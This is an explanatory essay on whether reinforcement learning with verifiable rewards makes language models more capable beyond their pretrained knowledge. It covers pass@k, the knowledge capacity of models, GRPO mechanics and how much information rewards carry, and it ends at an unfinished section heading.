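# Does scaling reinforcement learning for reasoning make language models more capable in general, beyond what they know?

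## The question and the ideas it rests on

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Its developers can make it better at answering questions by adding to the facts it has learned or by improving how it uses them. Whether it can correctly give the year a minor Portuguese botanist died depends almost entirely on whether it learned that date in training, and reasoning at length will not help. By contrast, a new puzzle about who sits beside whom at a round table contains every fact needed to solve it, so success depends on working through those facts correctly.

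From GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI's models improved mainly through larger training runs on text, which taught them far more facts, among other things. Since late 2024, developers have also used growing amounts of computing power ("compute") for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, on problems whose answers a program can check. Researchers disagree about whether this makes models more capable in general, better only at the kinds of problems they trained on, or better at using what they had already learned.

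OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) compares a model that did better on factual recall with one that did better on mathematical reasoning. GPT‑4.5, then the company's largest chat model, answered straight away, while the smaller o3-mini had been trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length first. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, GPT‑4.5 got 62.5% right and o3-mini 15%. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, GPT‑4.5 scored 36.7% and o3-mini 87.3%. This is only an illustration, because the models differ in size as well as in training, and a small model would probably hold fewer facts however its developers trained it. Most work also draws on both abilities, and each model led on one of two programming tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, which consists of problems from real software projects, o3-mini scored 61% and GPT‑4.5 38%.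 On SWE-Lancer Diamond, which consists of freelance jobs, o3-mini scored 10.8% and GPT‑4.5 32.6%.

### How developers build a reasoning model

A model's parameters are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine the probability of each possible continuation of a text. All training adjusts these numbers. In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs the model over trillions of tokens of text and adjusts the parameters so that it predicts each next token a little better. The model learns dates, grammar, French and the way proofs usually go all through this same process, because each helps with prediction.

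A model that has only been pretrained may continue a question with another question as readily as with an answer. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this by training the model to imitate example answers. People or a stronger model may write these examples. Training on a stronger model's answers is called distillation.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model learns from its own answers instead of imitating examples. Each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Sebastian Raschka's *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* describes the older form, in which people rank answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and its predictions serve as the score. Reasoning RL replaces the second model with a program that marks each answer right or wrong, by checking a mathematics answer against the known solution or running the model's code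 against tests. Many papers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, write the goal down compactly. A checker $V$ takes a problem $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the average reward as large as possible:

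$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[V(x,y)]$$

Here $D$ is the collection of training problems and $\pi_\theta$ is the model, viewed as a probability distribution over answers. The second expectation matters most for the dispute because the answers come from the model itself, so training can only reward what the model happens to produce. Each complete sampled answer, including its reasoning, is called a rollout.

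The reasoning inside a rollout is a chain of thought, the intermediate steps that the model writes before its final answer. The model computes each token from all the text before it, so it can use these steps to work out the answer. A model can write a chain of thought without any RL, if somebody prompts it to or if SFT gave it examples. Reasoning RL reinforces whichever chains end in correct answers. Developers cap the combined length of the chain and the final answer, and this cap, the token budget, limits how much reasoning the model can write.

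The usual order is pretraining, SFT, RL, but developers vary it. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), the reasoning version of Olmo 3, a model family whose training is openly documented, went through pretraining, "mid-training", an extension to longer texts, SFT on worked reasoning, training on preferences between pairs of answers, and finally reasoning RL. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists another open model, Apertus 1.5, whose developers put RL before the preference stage, and an Olmo 3 variant that goes straight from the base model to RL without SFT. DeepSeek had already skipped SFT with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and Raschka recounts that RL alone was enough to make the model write out intermediate steps.

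These differences affect what a comparison with "the base model" means, because the base model is whatever model the RL run started from. In Yue and colleagues' mathematics experiments, that model had only been pretrained. In one of their coding experiments, it had already learned long reasoning by distillation from DeepSeek-R1. If RL adds little in the second case, the ability may still have come from the RL used to train DeepSeek-R1.

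### One attempt and many attempts

Much of the argument depends on two measures: pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is right, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) gave the now common way of estimating pass@k in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They draw at least k answers to each problem, count the correct ones, and compute the chance that k answers picked at random from those drawn include a correct one.

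$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

If one of four sampled answers is right, three of the six possible pairs contain it, so pass@2 is estimated at 1/2. Putting the observed success rate of 1/4 into $1-(1-p)^k$ instead gives 0.44, but Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased.

The same model, Codex, solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred samples each. On one of the problems, a single sample had a 0.005 chance of passing the tests. One attempt would almost certainly fail, but a hundred attempts would have about a 39% chance of producing a working program, and a thousand would have a chance above 99%. If further training raised the problem's pass@1, the chance that a single sample passes, from 0.005 to 0.9, the gain would be called sharpening, because the model could already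 write the program.

The gain would be real to an ordinary user. Pass@k assumes that someone can recognise the right answer among the k samples, and outside a test there is often nobody who can. A version of Codex with more fine-tuning solved 77.5% of the problems when the tests were used to choose among a hundred samples, but only 44.5% when the chosen sample was the one to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token.

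Yue and colleagues extended pass@k from code to every task with an automatic checker, and used it at large k to estimate what a model can do at all. A model's coverage is the share of a problem set that it solves at least once in a large number of samples. Coverage can mislead in mathematics because a wrong argument can end in the right number. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a thousand random guesses would include the right answer about 63% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems by hand. They also concede that with an astronomically large k, even random tokens would produce a valid proof. A claim that a model can solve a problem is therefore meaningful only for a stated number of samples and a stated token budget.

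### Four claims that need different evidence

Debates about reasoning RL often run four claims together, though a person can consistently accept some of them and reject others.

The most sceptical view is that RL only sharpens a model, making it more reliable on problems it could already solve. Evidence for this would be a rise in pass@1 with no rise in coverage, meaning that the trained model solves only problems its base model also solves given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues are the main source of this claim and report roughly that pattern. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (2026) states that the claim would be refuted if the trained model could solve problems that the base model never solved with the same large sampling budget. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) summarises a reason to expect sharpening even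 before looking at any data. A model that never samples a correct solution to a problem is never rewarded for one, so the problems that most need a new method provide no training signal.

The opposing claim is that RL adds skills in the domains it trains. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues that these skills come from composition. RL improves the model at sub-tasks it can already solve, and the improved parts combine into solutions that the base model did not produce. For example, suppose a problem takes ten independent steps and the base model gets each right one time in ten. It then produces a full solution about once in ten billion attempts, which is effectively never. If RL on easier problems raises the success rate on each step to nine in ten, the full solution appears about 35% of the time. Whether to call this a new skill or a sharpened one is partly a matter of definition,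 since the base model could already do every step some of the time. Experiments can measure coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once, within a practical number of attempts.

If a simple intervention can reproduce a gain from RL, that would be evidence against RL having taught the model new skills. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes the question as still debated. It cites a result in which starting the answers of Qwen3, an open model, with a short cue such as "Alright" recovered much of the gain from RL. It also cites evidence that base models already backtrack and check their work, and that RL mainly teaches them when to do so.

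Transfer is the separate claim that RL on mathematics and code improves performance on tasks absent from the RL training data, such as interpreting a contract or planning a journey. Transfer does not require new skills. For example, the base model might check its work only rarely, and RL on algebra might make this habit routine on all tasks, which would be sharpening that transfers. A new skill, such as a trick for number theory, might not help with anything else. A clean test of transfer is to train a model with RL on mathematics alone and compare it with the original model on tasks unlike mathematics, with equal token budgets. Gains across many of these tasks would support transfer, while flat or falling scores would count against it. Commercial releases seldom allow this comparison because their developers change several kinds of training at once.

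The last claim is that more RL compute keeps producing such gains. Steady improvement on fresh problems with each tenfold increase in RL compute, over several such increases, would support this, while an early plateau would count against it. If RL can only sharpen, the base model's coverage limits what scaling can achieve, but that limit need not be close. In the experiments of Yue and colleagues, the base model's pass@256 was more than 40 percentage points above the trained models' pass@1, so RL could scale a good deal before reaching it. The gains may also be expensive to use. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, the philosopher Toby Ord holds that RL helps mainly by letting models make use of longer answers, which cost money at every use. Epoch AI replies that the data on RL scaling are thin.

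### Why forecasts of AI progress depend on the answer

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) bases a forecast partly on the sharpening claim. The forecast starts with the raw compute of a leading training system, which was growing about 3.55-fold a year. Much of that growth came from spending, which rose about 2.35-fold a year. At that rate, a system would cost 140 billion dollars in 2028, which Nesov finds borderline plausible, and 770 billion in 2030, which he thinks nobody will finance unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Once spending stops rising, compute grows only as fast as it gets cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. Raw compute would have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

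Text runs short at around the same time. Many large models are now sparse, meaning they use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. This saves compute, but Nesov estimates that sparse models need several times more text to make the best use of a given training run. A very sparse model trained on a 2028-sized system would need about 1,400 trillion tokens, while the recent datasets he cites contain 36 and 40 trillion. Text can be repeated about five times with little loss, and repeating it up to fifteen times still helps somewhat, but this would not make up the whole shortfall.

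Reasoning RL could make up for slower pretraining, unless it mostly elicits abilities that pretraining put there. In that case, the limit on what it can achieve rises only as fast as pretraining improves. Besides the pass@k results, Nesov cites an experiment called s1, in which SFT on a thousand worked solutions brought models to a level comparable with RL-trained ones. If so little data suffices, the ability was presumably there already. This inference is a bit loose, because worked solutions from a stronger model can teach new methods, and Yue and colleagues find that distillation does expand coverage. Nesov allows that with more compute RL may begin to create abilities, as it did for AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself board games, and he expects the uncertainty to be mostly resolved by 2028.

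The opposing view treats RL as a second source of capability that developers can scale in its own right. In the interview *Dario Amodei* (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic told Dwarkesh Patel that RL now scales just as pretraining did, with performance rising in proportion to the logarithm of training time on mathematics contests and a wide variety of other tasks. He compared transfer in RL to that in early language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of literary text and generalised poorly, and good generalisation came only when GPT-2 trained on a broad scrape of the internet. He expects RL to generalise in the same way as developers add more kinds of task, and says that gains already carry over from tasks a program can check to tasks it cannot. Amodei gave no measurements for this, and Patel observed that there was no publicly known scaling law for RL. Patel also asked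 why companies build practice environments for particular office programs if general learning is on its way. Amodei answered that they want breadth of data, as in pretraining, rather than coverage of each skill.

If he is right, a slowdown in pretraining need not slow AI progress overall. Nesov's financial premise is also open to doubt. By Amodei's account, Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year from 2023 to 2025, and if that growth lasted, it would pay for larger systems. OpenAI took a position between the two in its GPT‑4.5 announcement, where it said it expected better pretrained models to be stronger foundations for reasoning. The answer would also affect how small a capable model can be, since a reasoning skill that does not depend on memorising many facts might fit into far fewer parameters.

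Released models do not settle which of these views is right, partly because outsiders cannot be sure how they were trained. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, says in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of gains therefore came from RL and other training after pretraining. Nesov thought it very likely that o1 was built on GPT-4o and o3 on GPT-4.1. If he is right, some of the improvement from o1 to o3 may have come from the newer base model.

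## What larger pretraining runs added from GPT-2 to GPT-4

One explanation for why language models improved before reasoning RL is that larger models stored more facts. If that explains all of the improvement, developers started to improve reasoning only in late 2024. Testing this explanation requires estimating how many more facts the larger models could store and checking whether they improved at anything besides recall.

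### How much larger the models became

| Model | Parameters | Tokens processed in training | Training compute (arithmetic operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 1.5 billion | not published | not published |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | about $3 \times 10^{23}$ (calculated) |
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 1 trillion (rough guess) | about 10 trillion (rough guess) | about $6 \times 10^{25}$ (calculated from the guesses) |

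*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which presented GPT-3, gives the sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and GPT-3's token count. The compute figures use the standard rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter for every token. For GPT-3 that is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion. GPT-2's compute can't be calculated this way without its token count, but a model of its size trained on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens would have taken about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ operations, less than a hundredth as many as GPT-3.

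The figures for GPT-4 are much less certain. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI withheld the model's size, training compute and dataset, citing competition and safety. The guesses in the table come from Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and he gives no source for them. If GPT-4 is a sparse model, the true compute for that size would be lower, because the rule should count only the parameters the model uses for each token. Ord also estimates that pretraining grew about a million-fold from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and another tenfold with GPT-4.5.

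The number of parameters grew 117-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3. If his guesses are roughly right, it grew perhaps sixfold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, while the amount of text grew more than thirtyfold.

### How many facts a model can hold

Nobody can count the facts in a model trained on web text, because nobody has a full list of the facts in the text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, therefore invented as many as 20 million people, each with a randomly chosen name, birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer. They turned these details into short English biographies, trained models from scratch on nothing else, and measured how well each model could recall the details.

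Random choice makes the information easy to count. A birth date picked from 67,200 possibilities takes about 16 bits to specify, and a birth city picked from 200 takes 7.6. All the details of one person come to 47.6 bits, plus some for the name. Allen-Zhu and Li then credit a model with bits according to how confidently it predicts the right details, and divide by its number of parameters $P$:

$$R = \frac{N\log_2\dfrac{N_0}{e^{p_1}} + N\log_2\dfrac{S_0}{e^{p_2}}}{P}$$

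Here $N$ is the number of people, $N_0$ the number of possible names (160 million) and $S_0$ the number of possible sets of details. The losses $p_1$ and $p_2$ measure how badly the model predicts the names and the details. If the model predicts every detail correctly and with certainty, $p_2$ is 0 and the second term comes to 47.6 bits per person. If it can only guess evenly among all the possible sets, $e^{p_2}$ equals $S_0$ and the term is zero.

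Models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters all peaked at about 2 bits per parameter, whether they were deep and narrow or shallow and wide, and none exceeded 2.3. At that rate, a model needs about half a billion parameters to hold the 20 million biographies, which contain about a billion bits.

The models could do more than recite the biographies. After Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people ("What is the birthday of Anya Briar Forger?"), the models could answer questions about the other half. This depended on the varied wording of the biographies. When each fact always appeared in the same sentence, models could complete the sentence but almost never answer a question about the fact.

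The figure of 2 bits also depends on repetition. The models reached it after training on each fact about 1,000 times, in different words, but stored only about 1 bit per parameter after 100 repetitions. Text of no use lowered capacity further. When seven-eighths of the training text described other invented people, each of whom rarely appeared more than once, capacity for the useful facts fell twentyfold at 100 repetitions and threefold at 300. Adding a marker, similar to a web address, to the start of each useful biography reduced the twentyfold loss to twofold.

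Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much information a model can store. They trained small models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on strings of 64 random tokens. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048, so a string took 704 bits to write down. A model that has memorised a string predicts its tokens well, so the string can be encoded in fewer bits. The number of bits saved is the number memorised. As the researchers added more strings, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 bits of precision instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

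The two figures differ partly because they measure different things. Morris and colleagues count everything a model retains about random strings, while Allen-Zhu and Li count only the facts, and their models also had to learn the English around those facts. Neither figure holds in every setting. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applies the method of Morris and colleagues to random labels and very small transformers, the smallest of which stored only about 5,000 bits, and reports about 0.8 bits per parameter.

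At 2 bits per parameter, GPT-2 could hold 3 billion bits, or about 0.4 gigabytes, and GPT-3 350 billion bits, or about 44 gigabytes. Allen-Zhu and Li roughly estimate that 14 billion bits is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. GPT-3's capacity would be 25 times that.

The 44 gigabytes is an upper limit on what GPT-3 knew, and the real figure could be far lower. The 2-bit figure comes from experiments on models of up to half a billion parameters, trained only on biographies. GPT-3 had to use its parameters for grammar, several languages, writing styles and some programming as well as facts. Most facts also came up far too rarely in training to be stored at that rate. Brown and colleagues report that GPT-3 was trained on its Wikipedia text 3.4 times over, but on less than half of its filtered web pages. A date that appeared only in one Wikipedia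 article would therefore have come up three or four times, compared with a thousand times in the experiments.

Limited capacity also affects what a model learns. When Morris and colleagues moved from random strings to real text, models trained on small datasets memorised individual passages. Once the dataset held more information than the model could store, the model memorised individual passages less and predicted new text better. They suggest that a model without room for each passage has to learn patterns that passages share. Developers now train far beyond this point. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 3.6 gigabytes.

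The experiment shows that large datasets push models away from storing particular passages. It doesn't establish that the models learn to reason, or show how much of what they learn instead is skill. In this framework, "generalisation" covers whatever a model knows about text at large. That would include any fact that thousands of pages repeat, such as the capital of France, as well as rules, such as the one for carrying a digit.

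### What improved besides recall

Factual recall improved. On Natural Questions, a test of questions people typed into a search engine, GPT-2 got 4% right and GPT-3 got 29.9%, without looking anything up. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, accuracy rose smoothly across the eight model sizes that Brown and colleagues trained, and the largest reached 71.2%.

Even these scores depend on more than what the model knows. GPT-3 got its 29.9% with example questions and answers in its prompt, and 14.6% without them. On WebQuestions, another factual test, examples raised its score from 14.4% to 41.5%. The examples didn't change its parameters or contain the answers to the test questions, so GPT-3 must have had many more of the facts than it showed without them. The examples probably indicated what kind of answer the test required.

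Brown and colleagues mainly studied how language models learn from examples in the prompt. They ran their models on more than forty tests with no examples, with one, and with as many as would fit, usually between 10 and 100. Larger models did better in all three settings, and they often benefited more from the examples. One task was to recover a word with a random space or punctuation mark inserted between its letters. GPT-3 succeeded 8% of the time from instructions alone, 45% with one example and 67% with many. Such strings are probably rare on the web, so memorisation is unlikely to explain these results. However, no model of any size could reliably read a word spelled backwards, which is hard for a program that processes text in chunks of several letters.

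Arithmetic improved more abruptly. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, 80% of three-digit additions and about a quarter of four-digit ones. The next-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got only about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions right and less than 10% of everything harder. Brown and colleagues checked whether GPT-3 had seen the problems in training, and found only 17 of 2,000 three-digit additions and 2 of 2,000 subtractions in the training text. Many of the wrong answers matched what a person would get by forgetting to carry a 1. This suggests that GPT-3 was attempting the calculation, since there is no obvious reason why failing to recall a memorized answer would produce that error.

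These comparisons are unusually clean because all eight models trained on 300 billion tokens of the same mixture of text. The larger models had more parameters, and so used more computation for each token, and this was somehow enough for them to learn a working procedure for arithmetic from the same mix of examples.

Some other gains are harder to classify. On 374 analogy questions from an American college entrance exam, GPT-3 scored 65%, more than ten points above the 13-billion-parameter model and eight points above the average applicant. Solving an analogy such as "audacious is to boldness" requires knowing the words and comparing how they are related, and the score doesn't show how much each ability contributed. On a set of logical-inference questions chosen to be hard for language models, every model smaller than GPT-3 scored at about chance, while GPT-3 closed almost half the gap between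 chance and the best system of the time. On another test, which asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance.

GPT-4 improved further on exams and programming, but it is poor evidence about the effect of pretraining. Outsiders do not know what went into its training run, and OpenAI also fine-tuned it with the older kind of RL, based on human feedback, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*. The eight GPT-3 models from 2020 are better evidence for the effect of size alone.

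### Whether facts and reasoning grow from the same ingredients

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, asked whether the best choice is the same for knowledge and for code, which they used as a stand-in for reasoning. They trained groups of models at nine levels of compute, with between 40 million and 8 billion parameters, and looked for the model size that did best on each skill. Models with more parameters than the usual recipe did best on questions that needed stored knowledge, while models with fewer parameters and more training text did best on code.

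This might only have reflected their training text, which was 58% knowledge-rich documents and 20% code. So Roberts and colleagues varied the share of code from 11% to 84% and the share of knowledge from 22% to 85%. With more code in the mixture, the best model size for code at a given amount of compute increased, and likewise for knowledge. But at equal shares, the best model for knowledge was still larger. They suspect that facts are harder to compress than code. A rule of syntax applies to every program in a language, but knowing one person's birthday doesn't help predict anyone else's.

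The result is suggestive, but it comes from runs far below GPT-4's scale. Roberts and colleagues could vary the mixture only at their smallest compute level, about one fifty-thousandth of GPT-3's. Even their largest runs used about a hundredth of GPT-3's compute, and knowledge tasks favoured extra parameters most strongly at the low end. They scored models on the probability assigned to the correct answer, which for code is different from testing whether a model can write a working program. They also acknowledge that code is an imperfect stand-in for reasoning. Tests covering many programming languages favoured larger models than tests of Python alone did, perhaps because using a rarely seen language depends largely on remembering facts about it.

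Mixture-of-experts models offer another way to separate recall from reasoning. In these sparse models, some layers contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called "experts", and a small selector picks one or a few of them for each token. Adding experts lets the model store more with hardly any more computation per token. In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) held the computation per token fixed while adding experts. Recall kept improving, while reasoning levelled off. They also proved that there are graph problems (problems about networks of points and links) that no number of experts of a given width can solve, although an ordinary model only slightly wider solves them easily.

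The biography experiments fit with this. Allen-Zhu and Li tested a model with 32 experts per layer, which used less than a tenth of its parameters for any one token. An ordinary model could store only 1.3 times as much per parameter, so parameters that are unused for most tokens evidently still store facts well.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. The questions were chosen so that nobody could work out the answers. For example, a model could guess that a university was founded between 1500 and 2025, but it would need to have stored about 9 bits of information to pick the right year. Each tenfold increase in size added roughly the same amount to the score, and the logarithm of size accounted for 91% of the variation between models. For mixture-of-experts models,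 the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number used for each token.

Li also compared older and newer models of the same size and found no significant improvement on the obscure facts. Other researchers had found that models of a given size improve quickly on standard benchmarks, so that a model with 7 billion parameters in 2026 matches one with 70 billion from 2023. Better training methods seem to have made models of a given size more skilled without increasing the number of obscure facts they know.

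These numbers warrant some caution, partly because Li works alone, at a company called Pine AI, and filtered the questions in a way that probably inflates the result. Li dropped any question that a stronger reference model missed and a weaker one got right. This removes ambiguous questions, as intended, but also favours questions on which bigger models do better. The improvement on standard benchmarks is also an imperfect measure of reasoning, because some of them, such as the exam-style MMLU, test a good deal of knowledge.

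These studies suggest that parameters store information and, in an ordinary model, also determine how much computation goes into each token. GPT-3 was an ordinary model, so its 175 billion parameters gave it more of both, which would explain why its arithmetic and its trivia improved together. Adding experts mainly increases storage, while running the same layers several times, as looped models do, mainly increases computation (discussed in a later section).

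Whether the growth from GPT-2 to GPT-4 mainly added knowledge depends on how we measure it. Measured in bits, it may well have, because the birthdays of a few million people take up far more room than the rules of addition, and the number of obscure facts a model can recall closely tracks its size. But knowledge was not the main addition if we count new abilities. GPT-3 could add three-digit numbers, unscramble words and pick up a task from a few examples, and a longer list of facts would not have given it any of these. So the base models that developers later trained with reasoning RL had already gained a good deal of reasoning ability from pretraining alone.

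## What one step of reinforcement learning changes in a model

Reinforcement learning for reasoning adjusts a model's parameters hundreds or thousands of times, using a score for each answer the model generates. How much the model can learn this way depends partly on how much information the scores carry. The effect on its stored facts depends on which parameters change and by how much.

### One step of GRPO

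The common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model samples a group of $G$ rollouts for one problem, and each gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 (right) or 0 (wrong). GRPO turns each reward into an "advantage" by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

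Suppose the model samples 8 rollouts and 2 of them are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right rollout gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the right rollouts a little more likely and those of the wrong rollouts a little less likely, in proportion to these numbers. In full, GRPO adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to increase the following quantity, averaged over problems:

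$$\text{mean}_i\Big[\text{mean}_t\,\min\big(w_{i,t}A_i,\ \tilde w_{i,t}A_i\big)\Big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The inner mean runs over the tokens $t$ of one rollout, and the outer mean over the $G$ rollouts in the group. The ratio $w_{i,t}$ is the probability that the adjusted model gives to token $t$ of rollout $i$, divided by the probability it had when the model sampled it. $\tilde w_{i,t}$ is the same ratio, clipped to stay between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. The clipping limits how far any one batch of rollouts can push a token's probability. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, if a token had a probability of 10%, there is no further benefit to raising it above 12% in a right rollout or lowering it below 8% in a wrong one. The last term penalizes drift from a reference model, usually the one the run started from. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the two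 models' output probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used these settings with a $\beta$ of only 0.001. It sampled 8 rollouts per problem and updated the parameters after every 512 rollouts. Some variants of GRPO, such as DAPO, drop the penalty.

Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If a model makes a mistake on the third line of an argument, corrects it on the ninth and reaches the right answer, training reinforces both the mistake and the correction. These errors in credit should roughly average out over many rollouts, since mistakes are more common in rollouts that end with a wrong answer, but they make learning slow and noisy.

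Rare successes count for more than common ones. If one rollout in a group of 16 is right, it gets an advantage of +3.87, but when 15 are right, each gets +0.26. If all the rollouts are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains a success about 1.6% of the time, so the model needs about 63 groups on average to get any signal. If it solves a problem 99% of the time, about 85% of groups contain only correct answers, which also provide no signal. Developers therefore look for problems of medium difficulty, and DAPO replaces the uninformative groups with newly sampled ones. Problems that are too hard at the start of a run can become useful later if practice on easier ones raises the model's success rate.

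### How much information the rewards carry

In pretraining, the model gets a correction at every token. Specifying one token out of the roughly 100,000 that GPT-4 uses takes about 16 bits. Toby Ord, in his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that each token still provides about 3 bits of new information for most of pretraining, when the model can already predict much of the text. A right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit for a whole rollout, however long it is. The exact amount depends on the success rate $p$:

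$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The result of one pass-or-fail attempt provides an average of 1 bit of information when the model succeeds half the time, 0.81 bits when it succeeds a quarter of the time, and about 0.01 bits when it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, because failure is then almost certain.

DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem in its first version and 23,000 in a later one. At more than 10,000 tokens per rollout, the reward provides less than 0.0001 bits per token. For long software tasks, where Ord thinks a million tokens per attempt is a reasonable guess, it provides less than a millionth of a bit per token. The tokens of the rollout don't make up the difference, since the model wrote them itself. (An agent that searches the web does take in outside text, but the reward for its work is still a single mark.)

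Suppose a developer scores a billion rollouts. The rewards carry at most a billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li measured a capacity of 2 bits of facts per parameter, so a model with 7 billion parameters could store about 14 billion bits. Even if the model stored every bit from the rewards, it would fill only a fourteenth of its capacity. Academic runs are much smaller. A run of 8,000 updates with 512 rollouts each would score about 4 million rollouts, whose rewards would fit in half a megabyte.

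The estimate for pretraining is probably too high. Ord checks his 3 bits per token against GPT-4, whose parameters he guesses take up about 30 trillion bits of storage, or 3 bits for each of 10 trillion training tokens. But this assumes the model could fill every bit of storage with something it learned. If GPT-4 stored 2 bits of learned information per parameter, it would have kept only about 0.2 bits per training token. The gap between pretraining and RL would then be 15 times smaller than Ord's figures suggest, though still at least 2,000-fold for rollouts of 10,000 tokens or more.

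Ord notes that his figures are upper limits, and that a model may learn much less in either kind of training. He adds that a checker could give partial credit, which would carry more than one bit, and that some bits are more useful than others. Whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters to the task, while much of what pretraining teaches, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, is of little use.

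The argument is strong for facts. Each person Allen-Zhu and Li invented had one of 67,200 possible birth dates. A model that had never read a person's date would have to guess it, and only about one in 4,200 groups of 16 guesses would include the right answer, whereas a single sentence of pretraining text gives the date directly.

The argument is much weaker for skills, because a few bits can have a large effect if they select something already in the model. One bit is enough to choose between two complete ways of tackling a problem, and twenty bits are enough to choose among a million.

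Game-playing programs are evidence that RL can do more than select among strategies a model already has. DeepMind's AlphaZero began with random play, so it had no good strategies to select, and it became far better than any human player at Go through games that end in a win or a loss. The comparison with language models isn't exact, because AlphaZero and DeepMind's Atari programs learned from more than one bit per game. AlphaZero searched ahead at each move and trained itself to match the results of the search, which gave it a detailed target every time. The Atari programs received feedback as their score changed during play.

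Ord takes these programs as evidence that RL teaches narrow skills in great depth. Training on one Atari game usually made it harder for a program to learn another, and DeepMind's Go program couldn't play tic-tac-toe. He suspects that as developers rely more on RL, language models will improve mainly on the tasks they practise, with fewer unexpected abilities elsewhere. That doesn't follow from the count of bits alone, because a language model already has broad abilities from pretraining, and a small adjustment might affect many of them at once.

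An experiment in an appendix by Cai and colleagues seems to be an example of this. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a purely pretrained model, by having it play Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker with a three-card deck, against itself. Between the first 5% of training and the end, the model's win rate against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite rose from 3% to 65%, and its score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 45% to 77%.

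Wins and losses at a three-card version of poker contain next to no information about algebra, so the base model must have had most of the mathematical ability already, and the training made it usable. It's less clear that poker caused the change, because Cai and colleagues give no score from before training and no comparison with random rewards, and their description of the set-up also mentions a negotiation game. The model might just have learned to finish its answers in the form the mathematics test expects.

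### How many parameters move, and how far

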